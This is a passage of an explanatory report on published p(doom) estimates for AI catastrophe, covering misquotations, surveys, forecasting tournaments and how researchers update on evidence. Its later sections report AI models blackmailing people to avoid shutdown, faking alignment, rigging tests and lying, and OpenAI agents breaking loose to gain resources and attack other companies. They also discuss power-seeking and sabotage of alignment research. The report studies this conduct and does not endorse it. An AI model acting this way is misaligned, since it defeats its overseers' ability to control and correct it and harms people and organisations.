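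Christiano is unusual in describing the same risk in both words and numbers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he called a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term" a "meaningful risk" and put it at 4 percent over one year. So when he told the Toronto audience in November that there was "meaningful risk" in the next 6 to 12 months, he could have meant a probability as low as 4 percent. This helps interpret only Christiano's statements, since another speaker might not call a risk meaningful until it reached 20 percent.

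### Errors in retelling

Some apparent disagreements come from reporting errors. Shendruk correctly quotes Hubinger's estimate as covering "the next decade", but a few lines later describes it as the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". Chen (2026) had made the same change six days earlier in the headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, which also drops "more than" and credits the number to Coxon, who gave none. All three details are correct in the article itself.

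Coxon's "by the end of the decade" is easy to confuse with Hubinger's "within the next decade", but the first means by the end of 2030 and the second means by September 2036. A 10 percent risk is equivalent to 2.4 percent a year over the shorter period and about 1 percent a year over the longer one. Reuters may also have confused the two phrases in its report of Altman's interview that week.

A worse error concerns Christiano's estimate for the next year, which is reported as 10 percent in some places and 20 percent in others. He told Patel that the risk of takeover was more like 10 percent than 1. The 20 percent estimate is from Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Shlegeris wrote that there was "maybe 20%" chance that within a year problems with misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, "because you are dead or enslaved" or because of collateral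 damage such as a major war.

Dellinger quoted Christiano and Shlegeris in the same article and attributed each quote correctly. Four days later Wilkins, who cites Dellinger's article, attributed Shlegeris's words to Christiano. Wilkins followed them with a sentence that Christiano did say, about the risk remaining "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies, so the two read as one statement. The next day 24 Канал's *Член ради директорів OpenAI каже* (2026) ("OpenAI board member says") repeated the error in Ukrainian.

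Christiano's 10 percent and Shlegeris's 20 percent are estimates for different outcomes. Christiano's is for takeover, while Shlegeris's covers a wider range of disasters, including wars and released bioweapons that leave humans in charge. Shlegeris's higher figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that he thinks takeover is more likely than Christiano does.

Wilkins also changed Christiano's coin-flip estimate. He wrote that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get" of avoiding a takeover "over the next year or so". Christiano's estimate covered three years and assumed that companies built AI as fast as they could. He expected better odds if they didn't, so Wilkins presented something close to Christiano's worst case as the best case.

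Other retellings lose the probability or strengthen it:

- Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that AI "may try to take over" within three years. This omits the coin flip and its condition, and an attempt might fail.
- Wells's own subheading is "AI will probably kill most of us". Christiano had said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below 50 percent, just as the favourite in a race with twelve horses usually loses.
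- The title of Patel's interview says that AI systems able to overthrow the government could be 12 months away. Christiano's one-in-three chance was that such systems would exist by then, not that they would overthrow anybody.

The estimate attributed to Pichai arose in much the same way as the one attributed to Christiano. A forum post based on a searchable index of podcasts credits Pichai with a p(doom) of about 10 percent, but that figure seems to be Lex Fridman's. Axios attributes it to Fridman, and the Argentine newspaper El Cronista reports that Fridman put the probability at around 10 percent while Pichai gave no figure. The same forum post lists Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate as around 20 percent, far below the 70 percent he himself had stated.

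Small differences in how sources report a number can matter too. Axios gives the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's p(doom) as 99.99 percent. Windows Central cites "multiple reports" for a figure of 99.999999 percent, presumably also his. The first figure implies a one-in-ten-thousand chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the second implies one in a hundred million. Shendruk's table gives Musk's range as 10 to 30 percent, while almost every other source gives 10 to 20 percent.

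Short headlines can avoid such errors. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) kept the words "more than" in its headline. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) included the outcome, the time horizon and a condition (that labs take no proactive steps) in its headline. The condition isn't quite the one Christiano gave, since a company could take some proactive steps and still move very fast, but readers would at least know that the estimate was conditional.

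### What the lists can and can't do

People who compile lists of p(doom) values often know that the values are hard to compare. PauseAI warns that definitions differ and that many estimates lack time horizons, and it counts social collapse after a large cyberattack as a possible form of doom, along with AI takeover. It still ranks everyone from highest to lowest, and includes a gunshot wound to the chest and a game of Russian roulette for comparison. The list also mixes estimates from different dates. It still describes Christiano as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and LeCun as working at Meta, so their entries probably predate their most recent statements.

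SFU's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* is a chart that accompanies a book on AI and extinction. It groups people by whether they think external controls on AI are sufficient, and flags those who lead or co-founded companies that build frontier systems. This grouping is more informative than a ranking because it separates people who reached similar numbers for different reasons. But the chart also places everyone on a single scale from 0 to 100 percent, next to a warning to treat direct comparison with caution.

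### What a comparable estimate needs

For anyone to compare an estimate with another, it needs at least four things:

1. an outcome definite enough for people to agree on whether it has happened
2. a start and an end to the period
3. any condition, or a statement that there is none
4. a number, a range or a limit

The estimates are also harder to compare because very few speakers say whether they have adjusted their numbers for other people's opinions, as Hinton has.

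Christiano's September estimates of 4 and 15 percent meet all four requirements. His coin-flip estimate does too, although people could argue about whether companies were building as fast as they could. Joe Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent by 2070 also qualifies, and his later figure of more than 10 percent qualifies as a minimum.

Hubinger's estimate and Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for extinction within thirty years lack only the third item, since neither man mentions a condition. It's reasonable to treat such forecasts as unconditional, as people do with weather forecasts, so both qualify. Shlegeris's 20 percent also qualifies on this basis if people can agree on what counts as living normally. Hubinger's and Hinton's estimates can therefore be compared. If Hubinger gives extinction more than 10 percent within ten years, he must give it more than 10 percent within thirty. That is compatible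 with Hinton's range, though Hubinger could still be far more worried.

Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of 5 to 50 percent within a year of human-level AI can be compared only with estimates that start from the same event. The figures from Musk, Emmett Shear, Kokotajlo and Amodei have no clear time horizon. Altman, Pichai and Hassabis haven't given a number. So no current head of a frontier lab has made a public estimate that meets the four requirements.

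Amodei could make his 25 percent estimate specific enough to compare by adding a sentence that states the outcome, the date and whether he has allowed for government action. For example, if this is what he believes, he could say, "I think there is a 25 percent chance that AI kills at least a billion people by 2045, allowing for whatever governments are likely to do."

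## What happens when many people are asked the same question?

Even when people are asked about the same outcome and deadline, their answers differ widely. Median estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similar this century range from 0.38 percent in a group with excellent forecasting records to 25 percent in a group of AI safety leaders. The format of the question also affects the answers. In one experiment, changing it cut the public's median answer from 2 percent to one in 30 million.

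### What AI researchers thought in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known survey, conducted in autumn 2023. The 2,778 respondents had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Nearly all of them estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but each answered only one of three randomly assigned wordings of the question.

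| Cause and deadline in the question | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. If five people answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 62 percent, the median is 5 and the mean is 16. Two newspapers can therefore both be right when one reports that AI researchers put the risk at 5 percent and the other reports 14 percent.

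The mean probability in the third row is 3.2 points higher than in the first, which is inconsistent because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. With groups this large, a gap of that size would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The likely reason for it is that a specific cause is easier to picture. For example, someone who thinks a burglary is unlikely may feel less sure when asked about a burglar climbing through the bathroom window.

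All the respondents also considered a world with machines that outperform people at every task, and divided 100 percent among possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a median of 5 percent and a mean of 9 percent. These answers should if anything have been higher than those in the table, because this outcome is at least as broad and the question assumes that the machines exist. They were probably lower because the question also listed good outcomes.

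Wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not give them a 50% chance of being able to do every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is more or less a set of tasks.

Only 15 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, so critics suspected that worried researchers had been more eager to reply. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, answers that the invitation didn't mention risk, that respondents were paid, and that about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5 percent among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the result, but it also suggests that respondents didn't think much about the number, and 5 percent may just be what people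 write when something seems unlikely but they can't rule it out.

Grace accepts that nobody knows how much of the 5 percent is literal extinction, and some written comments suggest the share is small. She ran the survey again in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 the results were still "coming soon". The 2023 answers predate most of the recent progress. Those respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but AI solved one in three years.

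### Who chooses to answer

People with a strong interest in AI risk give much higher answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, surveyed before it began, gave a mean answer of 50.5 percent, against 16.2 percent for the researchers. The audience answered almost the same question as the first one in the table. AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys, but most of the gap probably comes from who decided to attend.

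In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publication, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Their answers ranged from 5 percent, which was also the median among AI researchers in 2023, to 95 percent.

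Few people become leaders in this field unless they already think the risk is high, so their estimates may be skewed upward, even though they know far more about the subject than most people do. Critics of the survey added that the organisers had invited people largely from one circle of like-minded organisations.

People answering the summit's question could also count quite different futures in their estimates. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad.

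The same pattern appears among younger people in the field. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters whose views are common in the AI safety community. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. By comparison, 38 percent of the published researchers surveyed in 2023 gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

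### A survey that counted OpenAI's staff separately

Surveys rarely report lab employees as a group. One exception is *Existential risk from AI survey results* (Bensinger, 2021). In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted.

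| Group | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All 44 respondents | 30% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 21% |
| MIRI | 70% | 80% |

The median answer from OpenAI respondents was close to the 25 percent that Amodei later made famous; he had left the company shortly before the survey. But these respondents were a few researchers with a professional interest in long-term risk, so they did not represent the staff as a whole, and the outcome they were asked about included futures in which nobody dies. No respondent named DeepMind as their employer.

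Another team surveyed 75 people in overlapping organisations at about the same time and got a median of only 10 percent for existential catastrophe due to AI, which is surprising because its question also covered misuse. One reason is that fewer MIRI staff took part, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Bensinger's median was still 26 percent after excluding MIRI staff and people who gave no employer. The team with the lower median also used a multiple-choice list with fourteen options below 10 percent and two above 90, which makes low answers seem more sensible.

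Bensinger had guessed that at least 80 percent of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put a similar risk above 10 percent. Of the 19 who fitted that description, 11 did, or 58 percent. He knew the field well and still misjudged his colleagues, which is a reason for caution about Jacob Coxon's and Samuel Marks's 2026 claims about what AI developers in general believe.

### Specialists against superforecasters

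The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, held a tournament in 2022 to compare specialists with "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. The 169 participants estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, first in private and then in teams. Participants could win cash prizes for useful explanations.

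Ezra Karger, who led the research, said in an interview that the AI specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6 percent at the start to 3 percent by the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the specialists' estimate was still about eight times as high. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's view.

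Some of the arguments made no progress. A specialist would cite Toby Ord's estimates, and a superforecaster would reply that these were one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

The estimates depended almost as much on the outcome asked about as on who was answering. When the question was about AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the superforecasters' median rose to about 2 percent and the specialists' to 12 percent, at least four times as high in each case. The change of question could account for these increases without any change in either group's views about AI.

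Forecasters on the website Metaculus give estimates closer to those of the specialists. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), their mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent in March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points of that.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' accuracy on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Overall, the groups were about equally accurate. Both underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. On four tests of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, compared with 24.6 percent for the specialists. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance.

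That counts against the superforecasters on the speed of AI progress. But more accurate participants were no more or less worried about long-term risks than the others, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about using track records to judge forecasts of extinction.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute then held a longer and more organised debate between 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were very worried about it. It had chosen them because they disagreed, so the gap between their views isn't typical of experts in general. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the debate, and the median worried participant spent 31.

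In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent during the collaboration, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

Both groups thought AI would very likely surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (the sceptics said 90 percent and the worried group 88). They were also fairly close on the chance that AI would do terrible harm within the next thousand years, including extinction or a collapse in population or well-being. The sceptics put this at 30 percent and the worried group at 40.

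Much of the disagreement between the worried group and the sceptics was about timing, and the sceptics did not claim that AI is safe. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

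Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides' estimates closer together. One of the best they found was expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. A more promising question for the sceptics was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Karger says the sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent, still far below the worried group's estimate.

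### Where the lab figures fall

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about a catastrophe caused directly by AI in which more than 10 percent of the world's population dies within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' medians for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

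| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are conditional estimates, so neither row is the experts' overall p(doom). The same experts gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. They can expect an event of that size and still think a global catastrophe unlikely.

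"Catastrophe" needs a definition. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 areas of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years. If "catastrophic" meant extinction and the 18 risks were independent, humanity would have at least an 85 percent chance of dying out by the early 2030s (1 − 0.9¹⁸), so the experts must have meant something much milder.

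With fixed questions like these, it is possible to say roughly where the people at the labs stand:

| Group | Date | Outcome | Median by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction | 0.38% |
| AI specialists | 2022 | Extinction | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% (within 100 years) |
| AI experts, if progress is rapid | 2026 | More than 10% of people die | 10% |
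| Safety leaders at the summit | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% |

Amodei's 25 percent would be an ordinary answer at the summit. It would be unusual among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, since only about one in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 25 percent or more, but he may have been counting milder disasters than they were. Hubinger's estimate is more unusual. He puts the chance of everyone dying within ten years above 10 percent, while the median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 5 percent chance of a much smaller catastrophe by 2050, even with rapid progress.

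People at the labs may be more worried because they know more. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. If this explains the difference, some of the low estimates come from people who haven't encountered the arguments for AI risk. Field also describes two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't.

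Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain all of the low estimates. The sceptics in the 2023 debate spent a median of 80 hours on the arguments and ended at 0.12 percent. Worry can also be a reason for reading about AI safety as well as a result of it.

### One in 30 million

As part of the 2022 tournament, Karger's team recruited several hundred members of the public online and asked them for estimates as percentages. Their median for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2 percent, between the superforecasters' and the specialists' estimates. The team then showed people the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to one in 30 million.

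The first answer, a 2 percent chance of extinction, is 600,000 times the second, one in 30 million. In a world of eight billion people, that is the difference between 160 million expected deaths and about 270. A government would reorganise the economy around the risk if it took the first answer seriously, but would spend the money on road safety if it believed the second.

The lower answer isn't necessarily correct. When the team removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining number. They may have been using whatever scale they were given to say "very unlikely." Karger said in 2024 that his team hadn't yet tried the experiment on superforecasters or specialists.

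Grace doubts that her respondents had this problem. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to write a whole number would put 0 or 1 percent, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably come across other examples of rare events, gave answers that were similar to everyone else's or somewhat higher. This is a good defence of answers well above 1 percent. It also applies to Amodei, who has thought about the question for years. It is hard to believe that he says 25 percent but means one in a million.

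This defence is weaker when the number comes from someone who has just heard the question. Karger recalls a podcast in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, and then put it at about 15 percent. That is five times the AI specialists' final estimate in the tournament, though 15 can sound small in a conversation about percentages.

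The format may also exaggerate the distance between public figures. Amodei and Musk answered in percentages. Yann LeCun compared doom with an asteroid strike, which is similar to the list of rare events that Karger's team showed people. This difference could explain part of the gap between 25 percent and less than one in a million, but not all of it, because LeCun thinks the danger is small.

An interviewer can influence the answer just by mentioning a number. When Altman and Hinton discussed extinction in September 2026, each man's interviewer had suggested 10 percent. If the interviewers had asked about one in a thousand, both men might have sounded much calmer, even if their beliefs were the same.

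Stated probabilities also depend on the audience. One researcher who commented on Bensinger's survey had noticed himself unintentionally giving lower probabilities than usual to people he expected to be put off by high ones. A chief executive speaking to investors has a stronger reason to do the same.

Interviewers could reduce these effects fairly easily by not suggesting a number, mentioning familiar risks of very different sizes (such as rolling a six on a die and being struck by lightning), and asking for the answer both as a percentage and as "1 in X". If a guest said 10 percent and then 1 in 5,000, the audience would know not to rely on either figure.

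## Did the estimates move as evidence came in?

The best-known estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe barely changed between 2023 and 2026, although AI changed so much that most estimates should have changed too. In September 2026, Axios wrote that the circumstances behind the estimates had changed dramatically in a year, as AI became far better at working on its own, hacking and speeding up AI research. But the figures it quoted from Hinton, Musk and Amodei were all about a year old or older.

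### How far evidence should move a number

The effect of evidence is easier to work out with odds than with percentages. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, and 25 percent is odds of 1 to 3. The rule for revising them is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the disaster is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if it isn't. Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 10 percent chance her roof leaks, and then finds a damp patch on the ceiling. If damp patches are three times as common under leaking roofs as under sound ones, her odds of a leak rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25 percent.

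Amodei would have needed equally strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 3, to move from 10 percent, the bottom of his 2023 range, to the 25 percent he gave in 2025. But if his best guess in 2023 was the middle of the range, 17.5 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 would have been enough. That is fairly weak evidence, such as a bad result from an experiment that would go badly 80 percent of the time if AI were heading for disaster and 50 percent if it weren't.

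Dario Amodei may not have changed his estimate at all, since 25 percent was already the top of his range. He wrote in his January 2026 essay that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", a line quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026). That doesn't have to mean he raised his estimate, because people can get closer to a danger without becoming more likely to be harmed by it.

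The same evidence also moves some numbers much more than others. This is what a likelihood ratio of 3 does:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 95% | 98% |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is above 95 percent, could therefore learn something very alarming and hardly seem to move.

### Is the danger greater, or only closer?

Suppose, as before, that only superintelligence could cause the catastrophe, so the risk is the chance that it arrives in time multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. These invented figures show how the two can change:

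| | Superintelligence within ten years | Catastrophe if it arrives | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| It looks closer | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| It looks closer, and alignment looks easier | 80% | 15% | 12% |
| It looks closer, and alignment looks twice as easy | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |

In the second row, the risk doubles although alignment looks no harder than before, and in the third it rises even though alignment looks easier. So someone who raises their estimate hasn't necessarily become more pessimistic about alignment research.

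Many of the reasons people gave for alarm in 2026 were about timing. Evan Hubinger wrote in September that AI's self-improvement "is happening faster than we thought", the British radio station Gaydio reported. According to *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted on 10 November that AI able to match the research staff of a frontier lab would arrive in 2027 if development continued on its current path. Buck Shlegeris gave his estimate of "maybe 20%" in response to that forecast. Paul Christiano's estimates also seem to have changed mainly because he expects superintelligence sooner.

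Amodei's September essay gives one reason related to timing, the acceleration since the summer, and one related to difficulty, the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked other companies' computers. The swarm shows how badly a model can behave after a leading lab has trained it. Amodei stresses that it did little damage only because it wasn't more capable, and that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

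News about when superintelligence will arrive should have much less effect on an estimate with no deadline, if the forecaster is already sure it will arrive eventually. An earlier arrival can still make catastrophe more likely by leaving less time to prepare. Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, so losing a year or two should have increased his estimate, but he hasn't published a new one.

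### Who moved

The table includes people who described the danger at least twice, on dates that are roughly known. Some of the earlier statements are from before 2023.

| Who | Earlier | Later | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Takeover: 22%, no date (2023) | Takeover: 15% within three years (September 2026) | Up, mostly timing | Faster progress |
| Hinton | About 10%, no date (2023) | 10% within ten years is "not unreasonable" (2026) | Up, mostly timing | Expects the danger sooner |
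| Carlsmith | 5% by 2070 (2021) | More than 10% (2022) | Up | Didn't say which premises had changed |
| Kokotajlo | 65% (about 2021) | 70% (by 2024) | Up slightly | Unclear |
| Dan Hendrycks | About 20% (about 2021) | More than 80% (December 2023) | Up | Unclear |
| David Dalrymple | Extinction: 40–50% | Extinction: 5–8% (January 2026) | Down | Models are better aligned than he expected |
| Hubinger, on one cause of misalignment | 5–10% (early 2024) | 1–5% (late 2025) | Down | The problem hasn't appeared in larger models |
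| Jan Leike | 10–90% (July 2023) | Alignment "increasingly looks solvable" (early 2026) | Down, in words | Newer models are better aligned |
| Musk | 10–20% (March 2024) | 20% (February 2025) | Number unchanged, outcome different | None |
| Hassabis | Above zero (February 2024) | "non-zero" (July 2025) | Unchanged | None |
| Amodei | 10–25% (2023) | 25% (2025) | Unclear | None |
| Altman | "lights out", a worst case (January 2023) | "very low" (July 2026) | Not comparable | None |
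| Hubinger, overall | Doom: 80%, second-hand (about 2022) | Extinction: more than 10% within ten years (2026) | Not comparable | Self-improvement is faster than expected |

Christiano and Hinton became more worried because they expected powerful AI sooner. Dalrymple, Hubinger and Leike became less worried, at least about some things, because models were turning out better than they had feared. All five could be right, because superintelligence can be both closer and less dangerous than people thought.

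The changes also vary widely in size. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 would justify Daniel Kokotajlo's five-point change. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, would have needed evidence with a ratio of at least 16 to go from 20 percent to more than 80 percent.

Dalrymple's drop is almost as large in the other direction. He is a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body that funds ambitious research. To justify going from 45 percent to 6.5 percent, the midpoints of his two ranges, he would need evidence about 12 times more likely if humanity survives than if it doesn't. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he gave the lower estimate even assuming that alignment research makes no further progress. He is optimistic about using weaker but trusted models to supervise stronger ones, particularly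 because today's models are more aligned than he expected.

Good behaviour by today's models is evidence that strong only if it would be very surprising in a world heading for extinction. Many pessimists wouldn't be surprised, because they expect the trouble to start when AI becomes more capable than people. Dalrymple also changed his mind about six months before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies. His lower estimate is still alarming. Transformer points out that a 5 percent chance of extinction is higher than some estimates for nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics combined.

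### Hubinger and Leike

Two colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger and Leike, have given the clearest accounts of how lab researchers read the evidence. Hubinger published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in late November 2025, adapting a document he had written for Anthropic's staff. Leike, who joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, published *Alignment is not solved* in early 2026, with the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". They disagree less than the titles suggest, and Leike commented on Hubinger's draft.

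Hubinger thinks most current models are pretty well aligned, and he would probably trust Claude 3 Opus's considered values over an average person's. But he worries that researchers haven't yet met the difficult parts of the problem. Using Chris Olah's scale, he asks whether alignment is more like building a steam engine, where people can fix faults as they find them, or more like the Apollo programme. He sees little evidence so far against the Apollo comparison.

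One difficulty is supervising a system smarter than its supervisors. People can train away cheating if they can spot it in a record of what the model did, but not if the work is too complicated for them to judge. Hubinger says today's records are sometimes very long, but people can still understand them.

The other difficult part is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will also behave well where nobody can check. Early in 2024 he had given a talk on three ways this could go wrong, with a probability that each would be catastrophic:

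- **Learning to predict text could produce a misaligned model by itself (5 to 10 percent).** He has cut this to between 1 and 5 percent. He and his co-authors had argued in early 2023 that this kind of training would produce a predictor, not an agent with goals of its own, and that has stayed true as models have grown.
- **Later training could accidentally select a misaligned persona (10 to 15 percent).** This has happened, for example when models blackmailed people in tests or pretended to share their developers' aims. But the models mostly wrote down their bad reasoning where researchers could read it. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide it better.
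- **Training on long real-world tasks could produce an agent that seeks power (20 to 25 percent).** An AI trained to run a company for years would do better if it gathered money and influence and avoided being switched off. It might also pretend to be aligned so that training didn't change its goals. Hubinger thought labs had done too little of this training for anyone to have seen the problem.

Hubinger gives no new figures for the second and third risks. If the three risks were independent, the midpoints of his 2024 ranges would combine to about 37 percent (1 − 0.925 × 0.875 × 0.775). Cutting the first from 7.5 to 3 percent lowers the total only to about 34 percent. Hubinger didn't do this calculation, and the risks are probably connected, but it shows why he could accept a good deal of reassuring evidence and stay worried, since most of that evidence concerned the risk that worried him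 least.

Early in 2025, Leike was more frightened than this because of how the first models trained heavily with reinforcement learning behaved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rigged software tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most of these models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He wrote a worried memo to colleagues, but he later changed his mind and says the memo "didn't age well".

He bases his new view mainly on automated audits. An AI auditor puts the model being tested in a situation such as helping somebody shop for illegal goods, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another AI then judges the result. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

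Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested. The model became less suspicious and also behaved better. If the models had merely learned to recognise a test, it should have behaved worse. Leike was most impressed by how simple the remedies were. Some extra examples and training exercises brought the blackmail-like behaviour down to almost zero.

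He gives no probability of catastrophe. In July 2023 he had put it somewhere between 10 and 90 percent. His estimate could have fallen from 80 to 20 percent, a shift that takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16, and still been within that range. He was already fairly hopeful then. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that judging alignment research is easier than producing it, so people could get AI to do much of the work and check the results.

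That is still his plan. He agrees with Hubinger that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and says researchers are working "on easy mode". But he thinks they only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. He expects that people could still follow its work, and that it would then solve the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. A reader objected that human science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes, whereas thousands of copies of one model might all make the same subtle mistake, with nobody independent to notice.

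Hubinger also likes the plan but doesn't want to rely on it. The automated researcher must be aligned, which might require solving some of the hard parts of alignment first, and a lab in a race might not give it enough time. He particularly worries that a misaligned model could sabotage the research. A model could do this even if it weren't capable of taking over the world, because people would be using it to design its successor.

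Leike and Hubinger disagree less about what has happened than about how much it proves. For example, someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and then learn that the models of late 2025 behave well. If that good behaviour had a 90 percent chance in a safe world and a 30 percent chance in a world headed for catastrophe, her estimate should fall to 10 percent. If it had a 70 percent chance even in a world headed for catastrophe, her estimate should fall only to about 21 percent. Leike's optimism is closer to the first case and Hubinger's caution to the second, and the audits can't establish which is right.

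### What happened next

The events of summer 2026 weakened the case for relying on good audit results. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) give the pessimists' account in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name. They write that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, two months before the break-ins at other companies, and worked together to get resources and internet access. They also describe a similar incident at Anthropic, in which AI agents manipulated people during a cybersecurity test.

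These incidents show that good results in one set of tests can coexist with serious misbehaviour elsewhere. They don't refute Leike's measurements, most of which concerned Anthropic's models from the previous year. They also come closer than anything so far to Hubinger's third worry, because the agents gathered resources nobody had told them to gather. How much Hubinger should raise his 20 to 25 percent depends a lot on the separate question of whether long tasks in training caused this.

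Optimists can reply that the world survived the summer and the labs learned from it. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, had argued that alignment is easier than expected because people can fail many times and still be fine. The summer is also consistent with that view. But each failure has to stay small enough to recover from, and Amodei's botnet forecast casts doubt on that.

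### Who said in advance what would change their mind

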